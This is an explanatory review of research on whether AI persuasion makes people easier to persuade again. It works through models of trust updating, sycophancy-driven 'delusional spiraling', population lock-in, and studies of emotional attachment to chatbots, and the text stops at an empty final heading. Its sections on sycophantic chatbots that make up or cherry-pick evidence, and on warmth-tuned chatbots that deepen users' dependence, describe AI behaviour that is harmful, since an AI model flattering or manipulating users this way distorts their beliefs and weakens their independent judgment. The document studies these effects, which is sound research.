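# Self-reinforcing AI persuasion: whether being influenced makes people easier to influence again

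## What it means for persuasion to reinforce itself

Conversational AI systems can change people's opinions, and many people consult the same system week after week. Persuasion is self-reinforcing if each change of mind makes the next one easier for the system to bring about. Whether this happens is an open question, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

Suppose a woman opposes a congestion charge in her city. In March she discusses it with her AI assistant for fifteen minutes and comes away mildly in favor. In June she asks about a different matter, whether her children's school should merge with another, which she leans against. The assistant argues for the merger. This time she asks fewer questions and looks nothing up, and her opinion shifts further than it did in March.

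Persuasion compounds when earlier influence increases the effect of a later persuasion attempt on the same person. This requires an increase in the person's susceptibility, which is how far a standard persuasion attempt moves them at a given time. Their opinions can change a great deal while their susceptibility stays the same. Suppose a woman has a persuasive conversation with an AI in March and another in June. Compounding is how much further the June conversation moves her than it would have if she had spent the March conversation asking about tomato plants.

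### Four lookalikes

Persuasive effects can add up without compounding. If the assistant argued for ten traffic policies and each conversation moved her general view of traffic policy by one point, she would end ten points from where she started, which might matter a good deal in an election. But the tenth conversation would have moved her no more than the first.

One effect can also last, so she may still favor the congestion charge in June because of what she read in March. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. This persistence doesn't show whether she has become easier to persuade again.

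Someone who is persuaded in March and again in June may have been easy to persuade all along. If people differ in this way, the records of a thousand users would show a strong correlation between the two months even if no one had become easier to persuade. The classic treatment of this problem is *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981), a labor economics paper that asks why people who have been through something, such as a spell of unemployment, are more likely to go through it again. Heckman imagines each person drawing balls from an urn, where a red ball means the event happens. If the urns hold different mixes of red and black that never change, a run of red draws predicts more red only because it reveals what was in the urn from the start. If everyone instead starts with the same mix and each red draw adds more red balls, then drawing red makes later red draws more likely.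 To say that persuasion compounds is to say that it works in this second way, so that being persuaded once makes a person easier to persuade again.

Heckman also described urns whose contents drift at random, whatever the person draws. Similarly, a user might be easier to persuade for a year, perhaps after a divorce, and so be swayed in both March and June for reasons unconnected with the assistant. This can be mistaken for persuasion reinforcing itself. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, estimates that handled differences between people badly greatly overstated how much past work affected present work. Estimates of compounding from a company's chat logs are likely to be exaggerated in the same way. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who has the March conversation.

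Familiarity is harder to rule out, because people come to like tools they use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before the main persuasive treatment began. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during those weeks, though a side experiment in the third week had the chatbot present social media favorably to some users. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. From session to session, people rated it as more competent and useful and became more willing to take its advice, even when it retained nothing about them.

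If the woman had used her assistant only for recipes and train times since March, her trust might have risen just as much, and the outcome in June might have been the same. That would still be a concern, but stopping the assistant from arguing about congestion charges would not have protected her.

### What might change in the user

If compounding does occur, something in the person has to carry it from March to June, and trust in the system is the obvious candidate. Psychologists have long found that people are persuaded more by sources they consider credible. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that research on AI persuasion has largely neglected this effect, because participants usually meet the AI system for the first time in the experiment. Trust would lower the woman's resistance to the system's claims.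 For example, she would accept a traffic figure from it that she would have questioned if it came from a stranger.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a source matches how often the source is right. Someone whose assistant has been right forty times in a row should rely on it more, so rising trust isn't a problem in itself. The worry is that trust may rise for another reason, such as the person coming to agree with the assistant. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their reliance to an AI adviser's accuracy only when the experimenters showed them the correct answers, feedback that people don't get on policy questions such as congestion charges.

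Checking habits could change too. Resisting an argument partly involves looking things up and thinking of objections, and a person who has let the assistant do both for three months may be out of practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged news items as real or fake over a month, with help from a chatbot that argued for the correct answer. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while they had its help. When they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start.

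This evidence is suggestive at most. The study had no control group working without the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Tiredness, or a brief habit of relying on the chatbot that wore off between sessions, would explain the results about as well as a lasting loss of skill.

Persuasion could also reinforce itself by changing source preference, which is whom or what a person turns to first for information or advice. Much of a person's resistance to an argument comes from other people. The woman's sister drives to work and would have told her in March that the charge was a terrible idea. If the woman now asks the assistant first and never asks her sister, she won't hear that objection. Akbulut and colleagues found tentative evidence of such a change. After five days, participants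 were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice in two of the three chatbot versions tested, but not in the version that drew on a questionnaire about the user. Since every participant talked to a chatbot, the study can't show how much their comfort would have changed without one, and reported comfort is not a direct measure of whom people actually ask.

### How persuasion experiments work

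Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with the same basic design. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), for example, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a randomly assigned conversation, either with a human or AI persuader or with an AI about something neutral and non-political. Afterward they rated the proposal again.

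The people who had the neutral chat are the control group. People's answers vary when they answer the same question twice, and some people drift toward the middle or pay less attention the second time. This happens in the control group too, and because people were assigned at random, the groups differ on average only in the conversation they had. If the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. That is near the average in large experiments, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likens it to going from mildly against beer to lukewarm about it after a chat with the barman.

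To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Velez and colleagues report one effect in several units. One openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That was 0.36 SD, which implies an SD of about 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that the data leave plausible, was 0.31 to 0.41 SD. The researchers also recoded one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote. By that measure, the conversation raised the share of people on the side it argued for by 21 percentage points.

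Percentage points on a 0–100 opinion scale measure how far opinions move on average, while percentage points in a vote measure the share of people who switch sides. A modest average move can switch many votes if many people were already close to switching. A 21-point effect in a vote is therefore not twice as large as a 10-point effect on a scale.

An experiment with one conversation per person measures susceptibility only once, however large the experiment is. To detect compounding, a researcher needs to attempt persuasion a second time and compare the results with those of a group that did not receive the first attempt. Jones and colleagues note that isolated conversations would understate the influence of AI systems if trust builds with use, and would overstate it if people learn when to disbelieve them. Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors leave future research to test whether repeated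 conversations "sustain or compound" the effects they found.

Repeating a conversation isn't enough to show whether persuasion reinforces itself. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model on the same topic, and who reported after each one how far their opinion had changed. Such designs are rare and valuable, but all 770 had all four conversations, so the data can't show what effect the fourth would have had without the other three. Because the topic stayed the same, a change in the effect from week to week could also mean that the arguments had run out, or that opinions had already moved as far as they would go. In addition, 2,644 people registered, and those who keep talking to a chatbot for a month may well be the ones who like it.

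A probe avoids the topic problem. It is a standard persuasion attempt on a new topic, used only to measure susceptibility. A conversation about the school merger comes closer to being a probe than a second conversation about congestion charges would.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic helps to show what compounding would and wouldn't imply. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let x be the shift toward the assistant's positions that the woman has accumulated so far, and let s be the effect of a first attempt. Between one attempt and the next she loses a share d of the shift, the decay rate. Each unit of shift also adds an amount g, the amplification rate, to the effect of the next attempt. After each session, then, x becomes

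(1 − d + g)x + s.

The term (1 − d)x is what remains of the old shift, and s + gx, her susceptibility, is what the new attempt adds. With s = 1, d = 0.2 and a starting shift of zero, the accumulated shift changes as follows.

| Sessions | g = 0 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 20.0 | 57.3 |
| In the long run | levels off at 5 | levels off at 10 | grows by 1 each session | accelerates |

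The shift levels off at s/(d − g), where fading cancels what each new attempt adds. With g = 0.1, that point is 10. The woman then loses 2 units between sessions and regains 2 from the next attempt, which is twice what the first attempt added. Her opinions stop shifting further even though she has become twice as easy to move. Persuasion can therefore compound without growing indefinitely. The shift keeps growing only if g is at least as large as d, and even then only until it reaches the end of the opinion scale.

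After three sessions the table's columns barely differ, so a short study that tracked only the total shift would struggle to tell harmless compounding from the runaway kind, or either from none. The total also depends only on the gap between d and g, so the shift follows exactly the same path when g is 0 and d is 0.1 as when g is 0.1 and d is 0.2. Slow fading can therefore look like compounding. This might well happen in practice, because a woman who no longer talks politics with her sister may keep the March shift for longer without being any easier to persuade. A probe would separate the two cases, since susceptibility stays at 1 when g is 0 and climbs toward 2 when g is 0.1.

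How often people use the system also matters, because d is the fraction of a shift that fades between one attempt and the next. If half of any shift fades in a month, d is 0.5 for someone who hears one argument a month, and a g of 0.03 makes almost no difference. For someone who hears one every day, d is about 0.02, and the same g is enough for runaway growth. This assumes that a daily attempt amplifies the next one as much as a monthly attempt does, which seems doubtful.

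The model ties susceptibility to the opinion shift, but trust could outlast the opinion that came with it. If being persuaded makes people warier, g is negative instead of positive, and the shift levels off below 5.

### Where the three views part

On one view, belief and trust reinforce each other. Once the woman accepts the assistant's position on the charge, she judges it more reliable because it agrees with her, and so gives its next claim more weight. Another view is that influence grows through dependence, in which a person keeps relying on a system for advice, judgment or comfort and increasingly wants to return to it. This could make her easier to persuade in June even if she had forgotten everything it told her in March. Others hold that influence limits itself, because attention is hard to win, opinions drift back, and people discount a source they catch pushing them. They can point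 to the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, where eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion about a tenth as far as one open conversation.

The disagreement depends on a few questions of fact. The loop between belief and trust requires that changing someone's mind raises their trust in the system that did it, that higher trust makes the next attempt stronger, and that either the shift or the added trust lasts until that attempt. The dependence view could be right even if changing someone's mind has no effect on their trust or erodes it, since a person can get into the habit of asking an assistant without ever having changed her mind.

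## The case that belief and trust raise each other

A person can check a train time an assistant gave her by going to the station, but she has no similar way to check what it told her about a congestion charge, since the effects take years to show and economists may still disagree about them afterward. To judge whether the assistant is a good guide on such questions, she has to rely mostly on her own opinions, and a source that agrees with them will seem better informed than one that doesn't. If the assistant changes her opinions, it also changes the standard by which she judges it.

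von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish two ways of judging a source. In outcome-based trust updating, a person compares what the source reported with what turned out to be true. Researchers can count how often a pregnancy test was right, because they eventually learn who was pregnant. In belief-based trust updating, a person judges a source's reliability by whether it agrees with what she already believes. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of a witness in a trial. The jurors will only ever hear the witness speak about this one case, so they have to ask how plausible the story sounds. Political questions are mostly like the trial, because they rarely come with the feedback that participants needed in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

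Judging a source by one's own beliefs is reasonable up to a point. Anyone who thinks her opinions are mostly right should consider a source that agrees with them more likely to be competent. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) point out in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* that scientists judge one another partly in this way because they can't observe a colleague's reliability directly.

People also seem to do this without prompting. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) had participants read short claims from sources that seemed more or less reliable. One claim was that drinking plenty of fluids helps a severe cough, and its unexpected counterpart was that valium does. The source was a nurse in some versions and a drug addict in others. Participants revised their view of a source based on how expected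 its claim was, and weighted the claim by how reliable the source seemed.

This evidence supports both halves of the loop, belief raising trust and trust raising belief, but only separately. The experimenters varied the claim and did not try to change participants' beliefs about coughs. For persuasion to compound in this way, a belief that an assistant gave someone last month must raise her trust in the assistant as much as a belief she has held for years.

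### Olsson's two equations

Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University, turned belief-based updating into the mathematical model that most later work uses. In it, a person hears messages from one source about one claim, which is either true or false. Her credence P is how probable she thinks the claim is, from 0 to 1. The source's reliability x is the probability that it reports correctly. At x = 1 the source is always right, at 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss, and at 0 it is always wrong. A listener who knew that a source was always wrong could believe the opposite of what it said.

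She doesn't know x, so she spreads her confidence over all its possible values. The curve τ(x) describes how much confidence she places on each value, and its average, T, is her trust. After a message that asserts the claim, her new credence is

TP / (TP + (1 − T)(1 − P)).

The top of the fraction is the probability that the claim is true and the source got it right. The bottom is that probability plus the probability that the claim is false and the source got it wrong, which is the other way the message could have come about. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

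Her trust changes at the same time. The new height of the curve at each value of x is

τ(x) × (xP + (1 − x)(1 − P)) / (TP + (1 − T)(1 − P)).

The fraction is the probability of the message if the reliability is x, divided by its overall probability. If she finds the claim probable, a reliable source was more likely than an unreliable one to assert it, so the message makes high values of x more probable. If she finds the claim improbable, the message makes low values more probable instead. Both equations use the credence she held before the message arrived.

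Suppose her initial trust follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, as in many of the published simulations. The distribution has an average of 0.67, and its density rises in a straight line from zero at x = 0. So she thinks the source is probably better than a coin toss but isn't sure. She then hears the same message three times. The table compares someone who begins undecided with someone who begins fairly sure the claim is false.

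| After message | Belief, starting at 0.5 | Trust | Belief, starting at 0.2 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The undecided person's trust doesn't change after the first message, because she had no prior opinion to compare it with. The second message matches the opinion that the first one gave her, and her trust rises to 0.70. The same messages at first move the skeptic toward the claim too, but she trusts the source less after each one. By the sixth message, her trust has fallen just below one half. From then on, she takes each repetition as a reason to doubt the claim, and her belief in it starts to fall.

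### The tipping point

A little algebra shows what separates the two cases. The change in trust after each message equals

V(2P − 1) / (TP + (1 − T)(1 − P)),

where V is the variance of the trust curve, a measure of how unsure she is about the source. V and the bottom of the fraction are both positive, so the sign depends on 2P − 1 alone. Trust rises if her current credence is above one half and falls if it is below.

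Her starting credence can be somewhat lower than that, because the messages raise her credence. With this initial trust, anyone who starts above one third passes one half after the first message. Someone who starts at 0.3 passes it after the second, and her trust dips to 0.61 before it begins to climb. The skeptic, who starts at 0.2, never passes one half.

The woman who opposed the congestion charge in March was probably closer to the skeptic. In the model, a message changes belief only through trust, but an assistant that argues well can also persuade through evidence, since a good traffic study can convince someone who doubts whoever sent it. Suppose the evidence in the March conversation moved her belief from 0.2 to 0.6, while her trust fell to 0.58 because the assistant had disagreed with her. Every later message for the charge would then agree with her, and it would take three of them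 to bring her trust back above where it began.

Under the same formula, an assistant gains trust faster when it tells people what they already think. If someone believes a claim with probability 0.9, one message supporting it raises her trust from 0.67 to 0.74, almost as much as three messages raised the undecided person's trust. If the model is right, the quickest way to make someone persuadable would be to agree with her for a while first. Trust and persuasion would then rise together in a company's logs even if changing her mind had contributed nothing to her trust.

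The V in the formula also limits the loop. If the person had the same average trust but held it as firmly as a Beta(20,10) distribution implies, the second message would raise it by less than half a percentage point instead of three. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year, and has often seen it proved right or wrong on other matters, may have so little uncertainty left that agreement barely changes their trust. The loop should be strongest when the source is new to people.

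### Counting evidence twice

The acceleration in the table comes partly from a mistake. After the second message, the undecided person trusts the source more because it agrees with her, but she holds that opinion only because the first message gave it to her. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) traces the problem to updating one step at a time. Once the first message has arrived, her belief and her trust depend on each other, because the claim is probably true if the source is good, but she has learned little if it is bad. Step-by-step updating carries forward her levels of belief and trust but not the dependence between them.

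A full calculation keeps it by treating all the messages together and weighing the combinations of claim and reliability that could have produced them. With the Beta(2,1) starting point, n identical messages multiply the odds in favor of the claim by n + 1. The undecided person starts at even odds and moves to 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and then 4 to 1, so her belief rises to 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.80. The step-by-step version reached 0.90.

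The rise in trust accounts for very little of that gap. Someone who keeps her trust fixed at 0.67 and treats each message as independent evidence still reaches a belief of 0.89 after three messages. Most of the gap comes from overlooking that the messages share a source, whose faults would affect all three.

The full calculation also changes the result for the skeptic, who is slowly persuaded instead of turning against the source. Her belief goes to 0.33, 0.43 and then 0.50, and her trust dips to 0.57 at the second message before recovering.

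Part of the loop remains even in the full calculation. The undecided person's trust still ends at 0.73, because a source that keeps giving the same answer is more likely to be a good one than a random one. That trust carries over to new topics. If the assistant now makes a claim about the school merger, on which she has no view, her belief rises to 0.73 instead of the 0.67 it would have reached before. The shift is 23 percentage points rather than 17, or 40% larger. A probe would measure this as compounding, even though she makes no errors of reasoning.

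The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for the skeptic. After three messages her trust is 0.58 on the full calculation and 0.52 on the step-by-step one, so a message on the merger would move her by 8 points or 2. The model predicts that persuasion should make people easier to persuade if they started out undecided or in agreement, and harder if they started out strongly opposed. Experiments can check this, though an average over both groups might show no effect.

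The 40% depends on two assumptions. The first is that people have a single level of trust in the assistant for every subject, although someone might well trust it on recipes and not on schools. The second is that its messages are separate pieces of evidence, which is reasonable if each one stands for a new argument, as Olsson suggests it might. If the user treats them as one source repeating itself, her belief stops at 0.67 and her trust never changes.

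The same loop can arise without Olsson's specific equations. In *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) start from general principles of rational choice and drop the one that expresses complete trust in a source. A person who follows the remaining principles acts as if the information might have come from the process the source describes or from some other process, and she shifts weight toward whichever was more likely to produce the message. For example, if she gets an email from an acquaintance asking for money, she trusts less that the acquaintance wrote it, because such a request is so improbable. Noor and Yang show that this leads to a form of confirmation bias, even though she applies Bayes' rule throughout.

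### How such updaters fare in simulations

If belief-based updating regularly misled people, we might expect them to learn to avoid it. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated the simplest case, one person listening to one source. The simulated person heard ten reports on a claim and updated her belief and trust after each. They then compared her final belief with the truth. They varied the source's real reliability from 0 to 1 and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. For comparison, they also simulated a person whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66 whatever she heard.

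Agents that updated their trust in a source ended up about as accurate as agents that left it alone, and slightly less accurate when the sources were fairly reliable. Neither kind could detect a source that was usually wrong. An agent that starts with mild trust takes a consistent liar's first reports as probably true, and the later lies then agree with what it believes. Starting out neutral doesn't help, because the equations give every message zero weight when trust is 0.5.

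Accurate background knowledge helped somewhat. Merdes and colleagues report that when the simulated people knew how often claims of that kind were true, their trust came closer to the source's real reliability, but their beliefs about the claim itself improved much less. When that knowledge was very one-sided, they practically ignored the source, which made them the hardest to mislead but also the hardest to inform. This is a mixed result for a view that predicts runaway influence.

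Individual runs turned out very differently, which the averages don't show. von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 people for 50 steps, with evidence that was right 66% of the time. For those who updated their trust, the order of the evidence mattered, so misleading evidence early on could have a lasting effect on their beliefs. Those who also talked to one another approached the truth fastest at first. People with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the updaters' networks had split into camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

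Hahn and colleagues examined these splits in 2024 using networks of 30 to 90 people. They counted a network as polarized if at least one person was almost certain that the claim was true and another was almost certain that it was false. People with fixed trust who didn't talk to anyone never polarized. Updating trust produced some polarization without conversation, and conversation produced more, even when trust was fixed. Their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects, and it grew with the size of the network.

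A user alone with an assistant is most like the isolated updater, the case where the splits were mildest. The simulations also include only one claim, so they can't show whether trust gained on one subject carries over to another.

Weatherall and O'Connor modeled people forming beliefs about several unrelated topics. The simulated people test claims themselves and share the results, but they discount evidence from anyone whose beliefs across all the topics differ from their own. They split into factions whose members agreed on every topic, even though the topics were unrelated, and the mistrust generally made their beliefs less accurate. Hahn and colleagues suggest that a similar process could explain why people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, since people who find a source credible about the first theory become more willing to listen to it about the rest. Both show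 that trust could spread influence across topics, but neither measures how much this happens in real people.

### When the chatbot agrees

In the models so far, the source says the same thing whatever the listener thinks, but AI systems often change what they say depending on the user's views. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views whether or not they are justified, gives belief another way to reinforce itself. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how this could lead users into extreme false beliefs. It cites almost 300 documented cases in which people came out of long chatbot conversations convinced of something outlandish, such as having made a fundamental discovery in mathematics.

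The simulated user starts out 50% confident that a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current confidence, so if she is 80% confident in the claim, she says it is true four times out of five. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each pointing toward the truth with probability 3/5. It reports one of them, and she updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

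An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, making it up if necessary. The parameter π is the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50% to 70% for leading models of that time.

The basic version of the user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward the side it supports. She becomes 99% sure of one side once it has twelve more reports than the other. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted a catastrophic spiral whenever she became 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds.

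With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. With a sycophantic one it was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of all conversations, because no true information reached the user and her first remark decided the outcome. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every value of π. Sycophancy accounts for the difference, because a user who leans toward a falsehood voices it more often and so receives more support for it from a sycophantic chatbot.

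Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which facts to present. If vaccines are safe and the user says they aren't, an impartial chatbot will give her a true fact that supports her view 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant has two facts to choose from, and at least one will support her view 64% of the time.

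The researchers also tested a version of the user who had been warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated both how sycophantic it was (π) and whether the claim was true. She spiraled far less often, and on average her estimate of π moved in the right direction. With a chatbot that could invent evidence, spirals were still significantly more common than in the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 they declined, because such constant flattery was easy to spot. The warned user spiraled more often with the truthful chatbot than with the one that could invent evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

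In this model, the basic user can end up certain of a falsehood without becoming any easier to persuade. Her confidence grows because reports supporting her belief accumulate, but a report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in the hundredth round, just as in the first. If tested on a new topic, she would be exactly as susceptible as before. The informed user, however, adjusts her trust. If a run of well-chosen facts convinces her that the chatbot is mostly impartial, she will give its later reports more weight.

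Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. This holds for reasoning, but real users can also protect themselves by getting information elsewhere. The simulated user's only source for all 100 rounds is the chatbot, while a real user might mention a discovery to a colleague or see a doctor. Experiments have to measure whether people seek outside opinions, and whether they still do so after a chatbot has agreed with them for weeks. They also have to find out what people do when they notice flattery. Studies the researchers cite found that some users became more skeptical, while others accepted the flattery and even liked it.

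### When everyone trusts the same system

The loop may also operate across whole populations. Companies train models partly on what users say and prefer, so opinions can pass from users into a model and back to users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback could entrench false beliefs until opposing evidence hardly shifts them, which they call lock-in.

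Their model has N participants, one AI system and its N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user combines her own noisy measurements with the AI system's announced estimate, and the system builds its estimate from the users' current beliefs. Each side weights the other's estimate by how confident it is, multiplied by a discount for trust. The AI system applies a discount of λ1 to each user, and each user applies λ2 to the AI system.

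Everyone wrongly treats these reports as independent. A user who hears the system's estimate doesn't allow for the fact that it already reflects her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion again. The system then learns from her raised confidence and passes it on to the other users, who make the same mistake.

Suppose that every user becomes slightly more confident. The system adds up N − 1 of these increases, each multiplied by λ1, and each user then takes in the total multiplied by λ2, so the original increase returns to her multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this product is less than 1, the increase shrinks with each round and users' own measurements eventually bring them to the truth. If it is more than 1, the increase grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. In 15 simulated runs with the product set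 at 0.9, beliefs converged toward the truth, while at 1.1 every run converged on something false.

The threshold looks low, since with 100 users a λ of just over 0.1 on each side is enough. But this depends on the AI system adding up its users' confidence as if each were a separate witness. If it averaged them instead, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1), the number would equal λ2, and lock-in would require users to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and knowledge an AI system gets from sources other than its users, work against lock-in.

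The researchers also tested the idea in a richer setting, with 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an authority that they believed to be an expert. The authority, played by the same model, had no information beyond the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the result shows the effects of trust but not whether people would trust such an authority.

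Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another site over a year. If users and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, the range of concepts in users' messages should narrow, and narrow faster whenever a newly trained model arrives. The range of concepts to do with morality, politics or religion narrowed among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5-turbo.

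The results on new versions were more consistent. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could examine. When they followed heavy users individually, all six variants of the analysis pointed toward narrowing, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and aren't certain what caused the drops. People's messages to a chatbot also depend on what they want it to do, so a narrower range of messages needn't mean a narrower range of beliefs.

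Like the sycophancy model, the basic lock-in model keeps trust constant. The AI system gains influence because it becomes more confident, and it would have to build that confidence from nothing on a new question. Its users would become easier to persuade in general only if being persuaded also raised their trust in it (λ2).

An experiment could test the model's claim that people don't notice when a system repeats their own opinions back to them. Researchers could give two groups the same advice and tell one of them that the assistant had learned it from people with views like theirs. If that group gave the advice less weight, telling users where advice came from would give them some protection against having their own opinions reinforced.

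## The case that influence grows through dependence

An assistant can gain influence over someone without winning an argument. Suppose the woman didn't change her mind about the congestion charge in March, but has since used the assistant to think through a quarrel with her sister, a rash on her son's arm and a difficult letter to her landlord. By June she opens it before she calls anyone. When it argues for the school merger, she would miss the assistant if it were gone, her sister hasn't had a chance to object, and looking up the enrollment figures seems like a lot of work.

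Any of these changes could happen without the others. For example, she might grow fond of the assistant and still check everything it told her.

Dependence does not fit the definition of compounding neatly, because using the assistant may be enough to make her easier to persuade, whether or not it has influenced her. In the simple model, her susceptibility was s + gx and rose only as her opinions shifted. If use alone raises it, her susceptibility is instead s + hn, where n is the number of earlier conversations and h is what each one adds, whatever it was about. With s = 1, d = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the accumulated shift is 2.7 after three sessions, 7.2 after ten and 12.5 after twenty, and it keeps growing as long as her dependence does. The twentieth attempt moves her 2.9 times as far as the first.

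If using an assistant is enough to make people easier to persuade, a woman who spent nineteen sessions asking about tomato plants would be as easy to persuade in the twentieth as someone the assistant had influenced in all nineteen. An experiment comparing the two would find no compounding, and researchers would see the effect of use only if they also tested someone who had used no assistant. Dependence produces compounding only if being influenced leads to more use. That could happen because the advice a person followed turned out well, or because the assistant convinced her that her sister was the wrong person to ask.

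### Emotional attachment

People can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less, as many smokers do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for the same pattern in people who talked to a chatbot designed to befriend them. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

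The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to a language model's internal activity to bring out a trait. They multiplied this pattern by a number, λ. At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal. At λ = +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and presented itself as invested in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates.

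People found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and slowly found the cold ones more engaging. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth.

Attachment lasted better. Averaged over the month, people felt 6 points sadder when a conversation with a relationship-seeking version ended. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. By the end of the month they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, though a single conversation had no detectable effect on this.

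It is harder to say how much of this was a growing need. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, slightly faster with the warmer ones. But the final week drove the rise, when people were about to lose their daily conversations and may have felt the ordinary sadness of something ending. When the study finished, 44% of participants gave up some of their time to say goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single conversation, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

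Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their distress rose or fell over the month. They found signs of dependence in 23%, who liked the chatbot less and missed it more. If both trends were pure noise, about a quarter of people would land in each of the four groups, so the comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed the pattern. When people also discussed personal matters, it was one extra person in 11.

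Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and the warmest version of the chatbot put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28, so companies could still increase attachment by making their models friendlier.

None of these measurements shows whether someone who would miss a chatbot is also persuaded by its arguments. Reliance was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among people who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This stronger reliance would have to carry over from personal conversations to policy ones to affect someone's politics. The trial did not test this, because each person had only one kind of conversation throughout.

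Attachment may carry over from one system to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to chat once a week with a generic chatbot. From the third week, participants began to see the chatbot more as they saw their own companion. A person who depends on one company's product might therefore respond similarly to a rival's. But the study had no comparison group of people without companions, so participants may just have been getting used to the new chatbot.

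### Whom people ask first

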